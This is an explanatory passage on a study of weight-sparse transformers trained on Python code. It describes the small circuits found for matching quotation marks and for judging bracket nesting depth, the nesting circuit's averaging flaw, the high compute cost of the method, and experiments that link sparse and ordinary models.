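In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up scarce connections. Sparsity also gives individual coordinates a meaning they lack in ordinary models, because rotating the stream would turn a few nonzero weights into many.

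For each of 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The mechanism needs nine connections. Both neurons detect surface features. Attention connects the opening and closing marks, so the model doesn't need a unit like the LSTM cell, which stayed on inside the string.

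In another task, deciding whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model does represent a property that spans several tokens on a single coordinate of the residual stream. An attention channel detects opening brackets. One head averages that channel's values over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the coordinate as a measure of nesting depth. A second head turns this measure into a yes-or-no answer.

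The unit was legible enough to show that it only approximates nesting depth, by averaging the number of opening brackets over the tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore treat long nested lists as flat, and the researchers found that it did fail on them. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar average.

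The researchers' description of the bracket circuit is also simpler than the circuit itself. They left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and combined some redundant parts by hand. They think the redundancy is harmless but warn that combining parts can hide superposition.

Weight sparsity seems to have removed much of the sharing of units between concepts, but in more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so training the largest models this way is not feasible. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

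Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. One coordinate in a sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines that began with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. This single number clearly tracked a property that depends on an earlier token. When they changed that coordinate on a line that shouldn't end in a colon and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to predict a colon. The same method worked better for the type of quotation mark.

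The ordinary model therefore seems to represent both properties as directions, even if neither has its own unit there. The evidence is limited, because training pushed the two models to match. But it suggests that whether a concept gets its own unit depends partly on how many connections the network can have, not only on how abstract the concept is. These models process only code, so nobody has yet run this test on clause boundaries in English.
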